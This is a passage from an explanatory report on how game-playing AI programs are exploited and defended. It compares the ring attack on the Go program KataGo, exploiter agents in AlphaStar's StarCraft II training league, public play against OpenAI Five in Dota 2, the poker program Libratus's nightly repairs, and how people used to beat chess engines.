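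The transformer had the same flaw. A ring attacker that had trained further against it won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, though it was so weak that it could hardly have won any of them by playing well. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

This is strong evidence that convolution is not the root cause. It is weaker evidence about how a transformer as good as KataGo would do, because this one played less well and had only a small fraction of KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers, and Tseng and colleagues report that the network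 handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, though it was still vulnerable. That test used a fixed set of positions, which is easier than facing an attacker that trains against the network.

Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because playing an opponent with the same blind spots does little to make a program explore. All the programs that fell to the ring attack probably learned in roughly this way, as did the new transformer. But the team reached this conclusion by elimination, and they have not ruled out a weakness in deep learning more generally. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train a strong Go program by another method, such as playing against a varied population of opponents, and then attack it.

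### KataGo in 2026

The May 2024 network is the most recent one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo's developers had just begun releasing a larger and stronger kind of network, but Tseng's team would have had to rework its software to run it. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an attack on that kind of network or on anything KataGo has released since.

KataGo has changed a lot in that time. According to the update log on KataGo's training site, the developers added another very strong large network in April 2026 and released the first official version to support transformers in July. They began switching self-play to transformers in late August, and the highest-rated network is now a transformer. The developers describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and say that training problems are probably still holding them back.

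These ratings don't show whether the ring flaw is gone, because they come from games between KataGo networks that aren't trying to exploit each other. The 2022 network also had an excellent rating while it was losing to the original ring attack.

In the interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the flaw is "still unsolved" as a research problem. Go Magic published the interview in March 2026, before the switch to transformers. The conversation may be older, since the host thought the original attack had come out "a year or two ago".

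The known attacks would probably fail against the current networks, as long as the developers have kept the ring and gift positions in the training data. An attacker trained against the current networks might do much better. The networks still learn mainly from self-play, and if self-play causes the flaw, the change to transformers alone won't have removed it.

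## Exploiter agents in AlphaStar's training league

DeepMind made the search for flaws part of training AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, whereas KataGo's developers repaired flaws after other people had found them. Of the twelve agents DeepMind trained together, nine were exploiter agents, trained to find weaknesses in the others.

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers that gather resources. They spend the resources on buildings, armies and new technology, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Both players act in real time, and each sees enemy units only near their own. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings.

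### Why self-play goes in circles

In StarCraft II, an army that is strong against one kind of opponent is often weak against another. DeepMind's October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* compares three units, the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal, to rock, paper and scissors. An agent trained by plain self-play can therefore cycle between armies, as it would between moves in rock-paper-scissors, and forget how to handle armies it no longer faces.

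*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) measured this forgetting in a simplified version of AlphaStar's training, by recording each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions. Over the course of training, this averaged 46% with plain self-play and 69% with fictitious self-play, in which the agent faces all its past versions equally often. But the plain self-play agent was stronger on average, with a much higher Elo rating (1,519 against 1,143).

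Agents trained by self-play also have trouble discovering new strategies. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more games, so training pushes it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft can work, it would have to carry out a long, precise sequence of actions by chance.

DeepMind therefore started every agent from a network trained to imitate human play in 971,000 recorded games, and penalised the agents during later training for departing from that network's choices. In the simplified setting, an agent trained without human data was rated 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used it fully.

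### Main agents and exploiters

DeepMind called its training population the league. It regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as they trained, and these copies stayed in the league as opponents. After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 of them.

DeepMind wanted the three main agents, one for each race, to play well against all opponents. They played 35% of their games against themselves and 50% against the saved players. The remaining 15% were against past main agents that they could no longer beat and past exploiters that had targeted them. If there were none of these, they played more games against themselves instead. DeepMind never reset the main agents.

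The three main exploiters tried to beat only the current main agents. An exploiter winning less than 20% of its games could practise on earlier copies of the main agents, much as KataGo's attacker worked up through a series of weaker victims. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had trained for four billion steps, DeepMind saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the network trained to imitate human players. The reset made the exploiter look for a new weakness instead of refining its last exploit.

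The six league exploiters trained against all the saved players to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. DeepMind saved a copy of an exploiter when it beat every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after two billion steps, and each time the exploiter had a 25% chance of being reset.

The October post compares the exploiters to a friend who helps someone practise by playing to reveal their weaknesses, and who doesn't have to be able to beat anyone else. All twelve agents used the same amount of hardware, so the exploiters took up three quarters of the league's training computation. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the extra computation as the design's main drawback.

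### How the league chose opponents

An agent learns little from opponents it almost always beats. The league therefore matched agents with saved players by a rule that favours difficult opponents. For an agent A and a possible opponent B,

chance of facing B = f(A's win rate against B) / the sum of f over all possible opponents

where f is usually (1 − win rate)^p. A larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues do not give p a value when they set out the rule, but an open-source version of the league, in DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, uses a squared weighting for main agents.

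Suppose p is 2 and an agent has three possible opponents, which it beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.07, gives the chance of facing each opponent, shown in the third column below. The last column uses a different rule, f = win rate × (1 − win rate), which favours evenly matched opponents. The league used this rule for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling, because an agent that loses every game doesn't learn much either.

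| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal chances | (1 − win rate)² | Win rate × (1 − win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The squared rule matters most when an exploit is rare. In a league of 100 players, a main agent might beat 99 of them 90% of the time and lose to a single exploiter 90% of the time. Learning to handle the exploiter as well as it handles the others would raise its average win rate only from 89.2% to 90%. The main agent would face the exploiter in 1% of its games if it met all the players equally often, but in 45% under the squared rule.

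### How good the exploiters were

The 70% threshold was DeepMind's criterion for a successful exploit, and it doesn't show how often the exploiters succeeded. The league also saved exploiters that ran out of time, so some saved exploiters may never have found a serious weakness. Vinyals and colleagues report that the main exploiters' performance fell over the 44 days, which they take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust.

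An exploiter needed little training compared with its target. By the end of training, each main agent had trained for about 190 billion steps, while a main exploiter trained for at most four billion between resets, about 2% as many. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later StarCraft II program, infers from DeepMind's results that an exploiter starting from the imitation network could become competitive with a main agent before its next reset.

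The exploiters' strategies were often narrow. Vinyals and colleagues counted the trios of players in the league that formed a circle, with each beating the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 of these trios included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The number of exploiters in the league explains little of this difference. If a third of the players were main agents, the ratio of trios with an exploiter to trios without one would be 26 to 1, but among the trios that formed a circle it was about 15,000 to 1. Newer main agents consistently beat older main agents and older exploiters.

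The main agents fit the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which circles of players that each beat the next become rare at high skill. The exploiters show how training against particular opponents brings these circles back. But the exploiters were probably not nearly as weak as the KataGo attacker, which played like a beginner. They started from a network that could beat most people who play StarCraft II online, though DeepMind tested only the main agents, not the exploiters, against the public. The league is therefore good evidence that a narrow agent can beat a better all-round player after much less training, but weaker evidence that a very weak agent can.

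### What happened without the exploiters

DeepMind also trained leagues with some of the exploiters left out. These tests used one map, one race and a shorter training period.

| Agents in the league | Main agent's Elo rating | League's score against other leagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

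The last column measures how exploitable a whole league is. The score is the expected result when two leagues are matched, each represented by the mixture of its players that is hardest to exploit. The exploiters affected this score much more than the rating, as one would expect if they mainly removed weaknesses that ordinary opponents seldom found.

The ratings may overstate the benefit, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run. A main agent that had practised against exploiters may have been better prepared for that test. A separate test avoids part of this problem. Without using exploiters, DeepMind trained agents to follow 17 hand-picked strategies and kept them out of the league. The league's main agents beat a growing share of these agents as training went on.

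An incumbent could train exploiters in the same way. It could let them play any number of games against its latest version, and each loss would use up only some computation. An outside challenger would then have to find a weakness that all of them had missed. But DeepMind's exploiters all started from imitations of human play and were penalized for departing from it, so they may have missed strategies that people rarely use. Exploiters that an incumbent trains from its own earlier versions could have a similar problem.

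### Results against people

The final main agents played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under limits on what they could see and how fast they could act. They reached Grandmaster, the highest level, with all three races and were rated above 99.8% of ranked players. They won 25 of 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other two races. AlphaStar was therefore not superhuman, and a loss to a top human player doesn't by itself reveal an exploit.

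The games were also a poor test of whether people could learn to exploit AlphaStar. It played from anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to practise against it or share what they had learned. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people played it repeatedly. They ended an earlier round of games when its anonymity was compromised.

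In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues examined recordings released by DeepMind and found that some Grandmaster players still beat AlphaStar easily. These players used uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, a very early attack with armed buildings called Photon Cannons. The researchers blame poor scouting, since AlphaStar rarely made an effective attempt to find out what its opponent was building.

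DeepMind already knew about the cannon rush. Its earlier post *AlphaStar* (January 2019) says that agents in a preliminary league favoured quick cannon rushes at first and discarded them as training progressed. DeepMind also included a cannon rush among the 17 strategies it used to test the final league. The main agents may have learned to beat their own league's version of the rush but not the versions that good human players used.

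The best-known defeat came in January 2019, when Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz won an exhibition game. That preliminary version had already won all five games against him and all five against another professional, Dario "TLO" Wünsch. Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019) combined the results into one score, but MaNa's win was against a different agent. The agents that won the ten games could observe everything visible to their units across the whole map at once, whereas the one that lost was a prototype with only seven days of training and had to move a camera around the map as people do.

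*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft fan site, says that MaNa scouted carefully and used a powerful army of Immortals to beat the program's mass of Stalkers. A reader's comment below the report says that the program responded in the same way whenever MaNa harassed it with a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and that MaNa recognised the pattern. That is closer to an exploit, but an anonymous comment and a single game are both weak evidence. MaNa was one of the ten or so best Protoss players in the world, so this was not a weak player beating a strong one.

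DeepMind used a different agent from the league in each game, so MaNa and TLO couldn't study one opponent over several games. Their ten losses therefore don't show that they would have failed to find weaknesses with more practice. An incumbent that varied its behaviour in the same way would be harder to probe than KataGo, which stayed fixed while its attacker trained. After the final version of AlphaStar appeared in October 2019, MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

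### Exploiters with assigned strategies

Huang and colleagues at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually became unable to beat the main agent. DeepMind had interpreted a similar decline as a sign of robustness. Huang and colleagues suspected that the exploiters had become worse at finding winning strategies, because doing so from scratch gets harder as the main agent improves.

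Their own program, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters one of 193 strategies extracted from human games to pursue until the next reset. Some exploiters start as copies of the current main agent and perfect a strategy that the main agent already wins with, to reveal mistakes in how it controls its units. Others start from the imitation network and learn a strategy that the main agent has trouble carrying out, to reveal gaps in its knowledge of the game. ROA-Star also learns to predict what its opponent is building and earns a reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

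The team trained ROA-Star and the rebuilt AlphaStar for ten days each on the same hardware. The main agent from each then played every agent in both leagues. AlphaStar's main agent won 70% of its games on average, but only 1% against its toughest opponent. ROA-Star's main agent won 84% on average and 44% against its toughest opponent.

Only part of this improvement came from the exploiters. In a smaller test, after five days of training, the rebuilt AlphaStar won 6% of games against its toughest opponent. The new exploiters raised this to 21%, and adding opponent prediction raised it to 50%. The rebuilt AlphaStar also had only about 5% as many training steps as DeepMind's original, so the original may have been less exploitable. And the toughest opponent could have been a stronger all-round player rather than a specialist. Still, the new exploiters kept finding strategies that made them an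 even match for ROA-Star's main agent, at a stage when the original kind had become less effective. Tseng and colleagues saw something similar in their nine rounds with KataGo, when attackers that had got stuck made a defender look more robust than it was.

Other researchers have tried to train exploiters with fewer resources. *TStarBot-X* reports that a smaller version of AlphaStar's league kept improving, but that its players were much weaker and less varied. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes exploiters that use information about the main agent they are attacking, so they learn to beat it in fewer games. This should help an incumbent more than a challenger, because an incumbent can give its own exploiters any information about its main agent.

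Huang and colleagues also gave people a better chance to find weaknesses than DeepMind did. Three leading Protoss professionals each played ROA-Star 20 times, in two sessions a week apart. The team encouraged the players to look for weaknesses in different ways, and they could study recordings between games. ROA-Star won 12 games against one player and 10 against each of the other two.

The team concludes that none of the three professionals found a strategy that could beat ROA-Star consistently. But although ROA-Star won most of the early games, its win rate fell as the professionals learned more about it. They could change their approach after every loss while ROA-Star stayed the same, so they might well have pulled ahead in a longer series.

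## OpenAI Five against the public

In April 2019, OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2. More than 3,000 teams tried to beat it over four days. This was a far larger test than ROA-Star's, in which three professionals had 20 games each to find a weakness. AlphaStar had played the public from anonymous accounts, but OpenAI Five's opponents knew they were playing it, and many worked together to find its flaws.

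Dota 2 is played by two teams of five, with bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the enemy base. Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along the lanes and attack any enemy units or buildings they meet. Players earn gold from killing creeps and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game usually lasts about 45 minutes.

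### Training without exploiters

OpenAI Five trained for ten months, almost entirely by self-play. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. It played past versions so that it wouldn't forget how to handle strategies its latest version no longer used.

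Each past version had a score, q, which determined how often it came up:

chance of facing version i = e^(q of version i) / the sum of e^q over all past versions

A version with a score one point higher than another's was therefore chosen as the opponent 2.7 times as often. Each new version entered the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. When the current agent beat a past version, that version's score fell by 0.01 / (N × p), where N is the number of past versions and p is the chance of facing that one. When the agent lost, the score stayed the same. Dividing by p corrects for the agent meeting some versions more often than others. Over many games, each score fell in proportion to the agent's win rate against that version, so the agent kept facing the versions it still struggled to beat.

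AlphaStar's league also favoured difficult opponents, but it included exploiters, agents trained to find flaws in the others. OpenAI Five played only against itself and its past versions in training, so training would probably not fix a flaw that none of them exploited.

OpenAI added variety to the game itself by randomising which heroes played, how strong they were at the start and which items they bought. It also left some decisions to hand-written rules, including what to buy and how to use the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. Training could not correct mistakes in those rules.

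### The one-against-one bot of 2017

OpenAI's first Dota 2 program played a one-against-one version of the game. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how it beat several leading professionals in August 2017. It won 10–0 against Arteezy, a top player. A newer version won 6–0 against Sumail, the best one-against-one player, who called it unbeatable.

OpenAI then let people at The International, Dota 2's yearly championship, try to beat the bot by any means they liked. They played over 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

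- A player could lure the bot's creeps away as soon as they appeared, and do this again and again until dozens of them were chasing the player around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell.
- Two particular items made a player much faster than the bot at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then needed only one more.
- A player could kill the bot at the very start by landing three to five difficult spells in quick succession.

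The creep trick most resembles the ring attack on KataGo, because the player wins without outfighting the bot. The third method relies more on ordinary playing skill. The players who managed it had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, at a time when 58% of players were below 3,000. OpenAI gives no ratings for the people who used the other two methods, so it is unclear how weak a player could be and still win with them.

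One professional, Pajkatt, had already beaten an earlier version of the bot by buying a magic wand unusually early. He baited the bot into a fight and healed himself with the wand. The bot misjudged who would win because it had never met an opponent who bought one so early. OpenAI added the purchase to the bot's training. OpenAI expected it could fix the weaknesses the public found in a similar way, but thought the five-player game would need a program that could cope with situations it had never seen.

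### The defeats of 2018

OpenAI Five played two games at The International in August 2018 and lost both, one to paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, and the other to a team of Chinese stars. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) says that both teams spent part of their match trapping OpenAI Five's heroes in situations the program couldn't get them out of.

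Trapping the heroes exposed flaws in the program, but the two teams may not have needed to exploit those flaws to win. OpenAI thought its program still needed more training, bug fixes and fewer hand-written rules. By April 2019 it had used eight times as much computation for training, and the new version won 99.9% of games against the 2018 version. That comparison favours the new version, because the game's rules had changed since the old one was trained. Even so, the 2018 program was probably just weaker than the people who beat it.

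### Four days in April 2019

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. In a post soon afterwards, the researcher Alex Irpan quotes an interview with N0tail, one of OG's players. N0tail was sure OG could win at least one game out of five, and thought that over 50 games OG would start winning very reliably. Irpan expected that, with so many people trying, somebody would find a trick that the program couldn't handle.

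OpenAI (2019) knew that its one-against-one bot would be exploitable through clever strategies, but it didn't know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. Partly to find out, it ran the Arena, a public competition, from 18 to 21 April. OpenAI Five won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%.

OpenAI Five won 3,140 of those games because its opponents abandoned them. Berner and colleagues explain that people often left when they were losing, or before the game started if they disliked the hero selection. A few probably left for technical or personal reasons.

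| What is counted | Total | Won at least once, or won by people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 7,257 | 42 | 0.6% |
| Games played to the end | 4,117 | 42 | 1.0% |
| Teams | 3,193 | 29 | 0.9% |

People rarely won, whether or not abandoned games are counted as wins for the program. Counting them overstates the program's record, because some had barely begun, but leaving them out understates it, because people were losing many of them.

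The teams also had few chances to improve. The average team played 2.3 games, including abandoned games, while N0tail had talked about 50. The failure of most teams is therefore good evidence that OpenAI Five had no weakness that people would find by chance in a game or two, but much weaker evidence about what a determined team could learn.

The first win against OpenAI Five took 459 games and came just over six hours after the Arena opened, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won in about 45 minutes. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that only three teams had beaten the program after 1,000 games.

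Meanwhile, players were comparing notes on Reddit and in chat groups. Vice's *‘We Will Win:’ OpenAI’s ‘Dota 2’ Team Is Crushing Humans Online*, written while the Arena was open, quotes the Swedish player Niklas "Wagamama" Högström, who pointed out that only the humans were learning. OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event.

The shared notes did little to help the average team. When Vice published its article, OpenAI Five had won 1,923 games and lost nine, each to a different team, so the public had won 0.47% of games. The public won 33 of the remaining 5,325 games, or 0.62%. But one team won ten games in the Arena, at least nine of them after the article appeared. Without that team, the public's win rate stayed between 0.4% and 0.5%. Stronger teams may have played early, which would hide some improvement among the others.

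### The team that won ten games

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) confirms that one team won ten of the 42 games OpenAI Five lost. The fullest description of how that team played comes from an unsigned article, Joyletto's *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*, so the details are less certain than the score.

According to Joyletto, the team avoided large battles and relied on split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in separate lanes instead of fighting as a group. The players also killed OpenAI Five's creeps before they could reach the team's base. Dota 2 makes buildings much tougher when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five had trouble destroying the base even when its heroes got there. The players used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and get away. Once OpenAI Five's Ancient was exposed,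 they could destroy it quickly because they had bought items that do extra damage to buildings and the program was slow to defend it.

OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman gave Vice a similar account of the Arena's winning teams in general. He said they used every weakness they could find, built up resources gradually and never gave the program a fair fight.

The program's training suggests why this worked. At one stage, Berner and colleagues noticed that its five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight anyone who came near, which gave up the resources in the other two lanes. OpenAI began penalising heroes for leaving their assigned lanes, although a later test showed that the penalty made little difference. Early versions also fell far behind when opponents avoided fights. The final version moved its heroes around the map more than people do, but still relied heavily on large group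 battles.

Vice reports that players also found the bots were bad at split-pushing themselves. If so, the program would have had little practice defending against it when training against copies of itself. This is probably a large part of why split-pushing worked, although nobody seems to have tested this by training the program against split-pushers.

The hand-written rules may have been another cause, since Brockman told Vice that some of the weaknesses came from them. Joyletto quotes him as calling the rules a clear weakness that more training wouldn't change, but Brockman thought the program could still learn to deal with invisibility.

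### Skill or exploit

GamesBeat reports that 115 players beat OpenAI Five in the Arena, with an average rating of 6,500. OpenAI put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile, so the typical winner was very good at Dota 2. Brockman had wondered whether people would find exploits that let even low-ranked teams win. Afterwards he said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against bots with hand-written strategies, and the winners' high average rating supports that. There was no sign in the Arena of anything comparable to the ring attack on KataGo, which came from a program that Go beginners could beat.

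Many of the 32 wins by other teams could have been good games by strong players. The ten wins by one team are harder to explain that way. Joyletto describes them as a streak, and WIN.gg also mentions a streak of ten. GamesBeat gives a win rate of 24% for teams that won at least once. Even at that rate, a team's chance of winning ten given games in a row is less than one in a million.

So the team had found something that worked repeatedly, but it might also have been exceptionally strong. Neither Joyletto nor Engadget names the team, so its record against other people is hard to check. But OpenAI Five had won all nine of its major games against professional teams in 2019 before the Arena opened, and a team that won ten in a row through better play alone would have to be far stronger than those professionals. It seems more likely that a good team found a strategy the professionals hadn't had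 time to find.

This makes the Arena useful evidence about challengers that are somewhat weaker than the incumbent and can carry out a demanding plan, but it provides little evidence about much weaker ones.

The restricted rules may have kept people from finding other exploits, because they ruled out most of the full game's strategies. Only 17 of the 117 heroes were available, and OpenAI had removed items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI Five's opponents may also have played below their usual level, because they were used to the full game, while OpenAI Five had practised the restricted one for months.

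The Arena was also open for only about 78 hours, so a strategy that one team perfected had little time to spread, and OpenAI had no time to train against it. If the Arena had stayed open for another month, low-ranked teams might have learned to split-push, or OpenAI might have removed the weakness as easily as it had dealt with Pajkatt's magic wand.

OpenAI retired the program from competition after the Arena. It then trained a new version from scratch with about a fifth of the computation, and this version won more than 98% of its games against the old one. The new version also learned by self-play. The players who had beaten OpenAI Five never got to try split-pushing against it, because OpenAI had ended its public matches.

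## Opponents that corrected their weaknesses: Libratus and chess engines

OpenAI Five stayed the same throughout the Arena, so players could reuse whatever worked against it. Libratus, a poker program built at Carnegie Mellon University, played four professionals for 20 days in January 2017. Each night it repaired parts of its strategy that they had been testing, so they could not keep exploiting the same weaknesses. The professionals lost heavily. Even the best earlier poker programs had been much easier to exploit.

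### Programs that would have lost less by folding

These programs played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt face up during the hand. There are four rounds of betting, in which a player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise by any amount up to all their chips. To start the pot, one player puts in a fixed sum called the big blind and the other puts in half as much. They swap roles after every hand.

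Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who immediately folds every hand loses 1,000 on half of them and 500 on the rest, or 750 on average.

The game has about 10^160 decision points, too many for any computer to work through, so developers solved a smaller version that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. During a match, the program treated all the hands in a group alike and rounded any bet that wasn't in the smaller version to a similar one that was. In a 2016 competition for poker programs, the margins between the top three were all below 24 a hand.

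Such close results can hide large flaws. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested the programs that finished second and third, Slumbot and Act1, with a simple attacker. The attacker starts by treating every hand its opponent could hold as equally likely. After each bet, it multiplies the probability of each hand by how often the program would make that bet with it. If a program is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and makes a large bet with 80% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones, the chance that it has a strong hand after a large bet is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 80%.

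The attacker then estimates what each of its possible actions would earn and picks the best. It looks only one action ahead and assumes nobody will bet again after the opponent's reply.

This was enough to win 4,020 a hand from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1, more than four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. The attacker did best when it only called in the first two rounds and started choosing its actions in the third. With 56 bet sizes to choose from, it won 3,763 a hand from Slumbot when it waited but only 763 when it used them from the start, because it bet too heavily before it had learned much about its opponent's cards.

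A failed attack could make a program look much safer than it was. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that did not group hands but whose strategy covered very few bet sizes. The attacker lost 536 a hand when it used only those sizes, but won 2,403 a hand when it could choose from 56 sizes and waited until the third round.

The attacker was simple, but it had access to how the program would have played different cards, which an ordinary poker opponent never learns. A challenger would need a copy of the program to attack it this way.

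### How Libratus computed its strategy

Brown and Sandholm built Libratus with three parts: a precomputed strategy called the blueprint, a solver that ran during play, and a self-improver that ran overnight (*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, 2017).

Libratus computed the blueprint by playing a simplified game against itself. For each action at each decision, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much more that action would have earned than the program's current mixture of actions. Suppose Libratus folds, calls and raises equally often, and in one simulated hand folding would earn −100, calling 50 and raising 200. The average is 50, so the hand adds −150, 0 and 150 to the three regrets, and Libratus will raise more often. If raising starts to earn less as the opponent adapts, its regret falls and Libratus chooses other actions more often. In a two-player zero-sum game,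 when average regret shrinks towards zero, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium, as they do in fictitious play.

The blueprint treated every hand separately in the first two rounds. For the last round, it sorted 2.4 billion possibilities into 1.25 million groups, which would have left flaws like those in Slumbot. But Libratus followed the blueprint only in the first two rounds. When a hand reached the third round, it computed a finer strategy for the rest of the hand, without grouping any cards. If the opponent then bet an amount this strategy did not cover, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that exact bet included.

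Solving only the end of a hand is risky because the best play depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, which depends on how the opponent has played so far. If a program assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint, the opponent can exploit it by playing differently. Brown and Sandholm's safer method adds an imaginary choice for every hand the opponent might hold: play on, or take a payment equal to the blueprint's estimate of that hand's value. Libratus looks for a strategy that makes playing on as unattractive as possible. If the estimates are wrong by at most Δ, the resulting strategy is provably at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one Libratus could reach by changing only its play in those endings.

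Brown and Sandholm tested the methods on small versions of poker, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra solving | 91 | 41 | 346 |
| Solving the last round, assuming the opponent follows the blueprint | 6 | 397 | 79 |
| Solving the last round with the safer method | 23 | 10 | 73 |

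The safer method cut exploitability to less than a quarter of its original level in every game, while the riskier one made the program almost ten times as exploitable in one of them. In another small game, solving again after each unfamiliar bet instead of rounding it cut exploitability from 1,465 to 119.

The proof doesn't cover everything Libratus did. Libratus used the riskier method once in each hand that reached the third round, because that method often works well in practice.

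### Three repairs a night

In the first two rounds, Libratus mostly played from the blueprint and still rounded unfamiliar bets. The self-improver addressed this weakness. Each day it chose three first-round bet sizes, based on how often the professionals used them and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint, and computed responses overnight. If a calculation had converged by morning, Libratus added the response to the blueprint.

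Sandholm, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, described the self-improver's work as patching the holes that the professionals had "identified and exploited". But the self-improver needed no data on whether a bet was winning. It could repair a gap simply because the professionals kept betting there, perhaps before they knew whether they had found anything.

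Libratus's repairs were also broader than KataGo's. KataGo's developers added examples of known attacks to its training, but Tseng and colleagues kept finding variants that worked. Libratus computed a near-equilibrium response to a bet, which should hold up against opponents who had not made that bet before. Bet sizes also lie on a single scale, unlike ring positions in Go, so adding one size reduces the rounding error for nearby bets.

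### The professionals' twenty days

The professionals, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialised in this form of poker. They played 120,000 hands between them and shared $200,000 in prize money according to their results. Libratus beat each of them individually and won by 0.147 big blinds per hand overall, or 1,766,250 chips in total. Brown and Sandholm put the probability of such a result by luck alone at 0.02%.

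The professionals worked as a team. *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* (Aupperlee, 2017) reports that they spent hours each night studying the day's hands and making new plans. Kim said they were "literally one step behind Libratus every day" because each apparent weakness they found either had never existed or was gone by the time they tried to exploit it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*, they never found a strategy that won consistently.

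Only some of this is evidence that the repairs worked, since Kim thought some of the holes had been mistakes by the professionals. Nobody replayed the match with the self-improver switched off, and Libratus might well have won without it. Before the match, the blueprint alone was about level with Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 competition. With solving during play, Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 a hand, without any nightly repairs.

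The repairs probably mattered more as the match went on. Sandholm said the professionals began betting more aggressively early in the hand to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus was strongest. That took them into the part of the game that the self-improver was repairing. Libratus also varied its bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand, so the professionals had to keep adjusting. They still had some time to use what they found, because Aupperlee reports that large holes sometimes took more than a day to fix.

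An attacker with a copy of Libratus would have been a much harder test than the professionals, who each played about 30,000 hands and saw only its bets and whatever cards it showed. In the full game, Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus only against these four people and Baby Tartanian8. Lisý and Bowling say their attack also works on programs that solve the end of a hand during play, as long as the program can give its strategy for every possible hand within minutes. The match shows that experts couldn't beat Libratus in 20 days of ordinary play, but not how exploitable it was.

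Go programs can't easily copy this approach. A poker hand has only four betting rounds, so Libratus could calculate from the third round to the end of the hand. Developers can also treat a king-high flush and a queen-high flush alike early in the calculation, with little loss of accuracy. A game of Go can last for hundreds of moves, and a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies, so nobody has found a comparably small version of Go that stays close to the original.

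### How people used to beat chess engines

Chess is closer to Go, because both players see the whole board and nobody can compute perfect play for the full game. A traditional chess engine searches a limited number of moves ahead and then scores the positions it reaches, partly by counting pieces, so it can miss a plan that takes longer to pay off. For years, people beat engines by exploiting this limit.

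People therefore avoided sharp fights and built up advantages slowly. In October 2002, the world champion Vladimir Kramnik won two games against the engine Deep Fritz in this way, and the match ended 4–4. Other anti-computer methods worked less well. Garry Kasparov chose unusual openings against IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 to make its stored opening moves useless, but this mostly led him into positions that didn't suit his style, and he lost the match.

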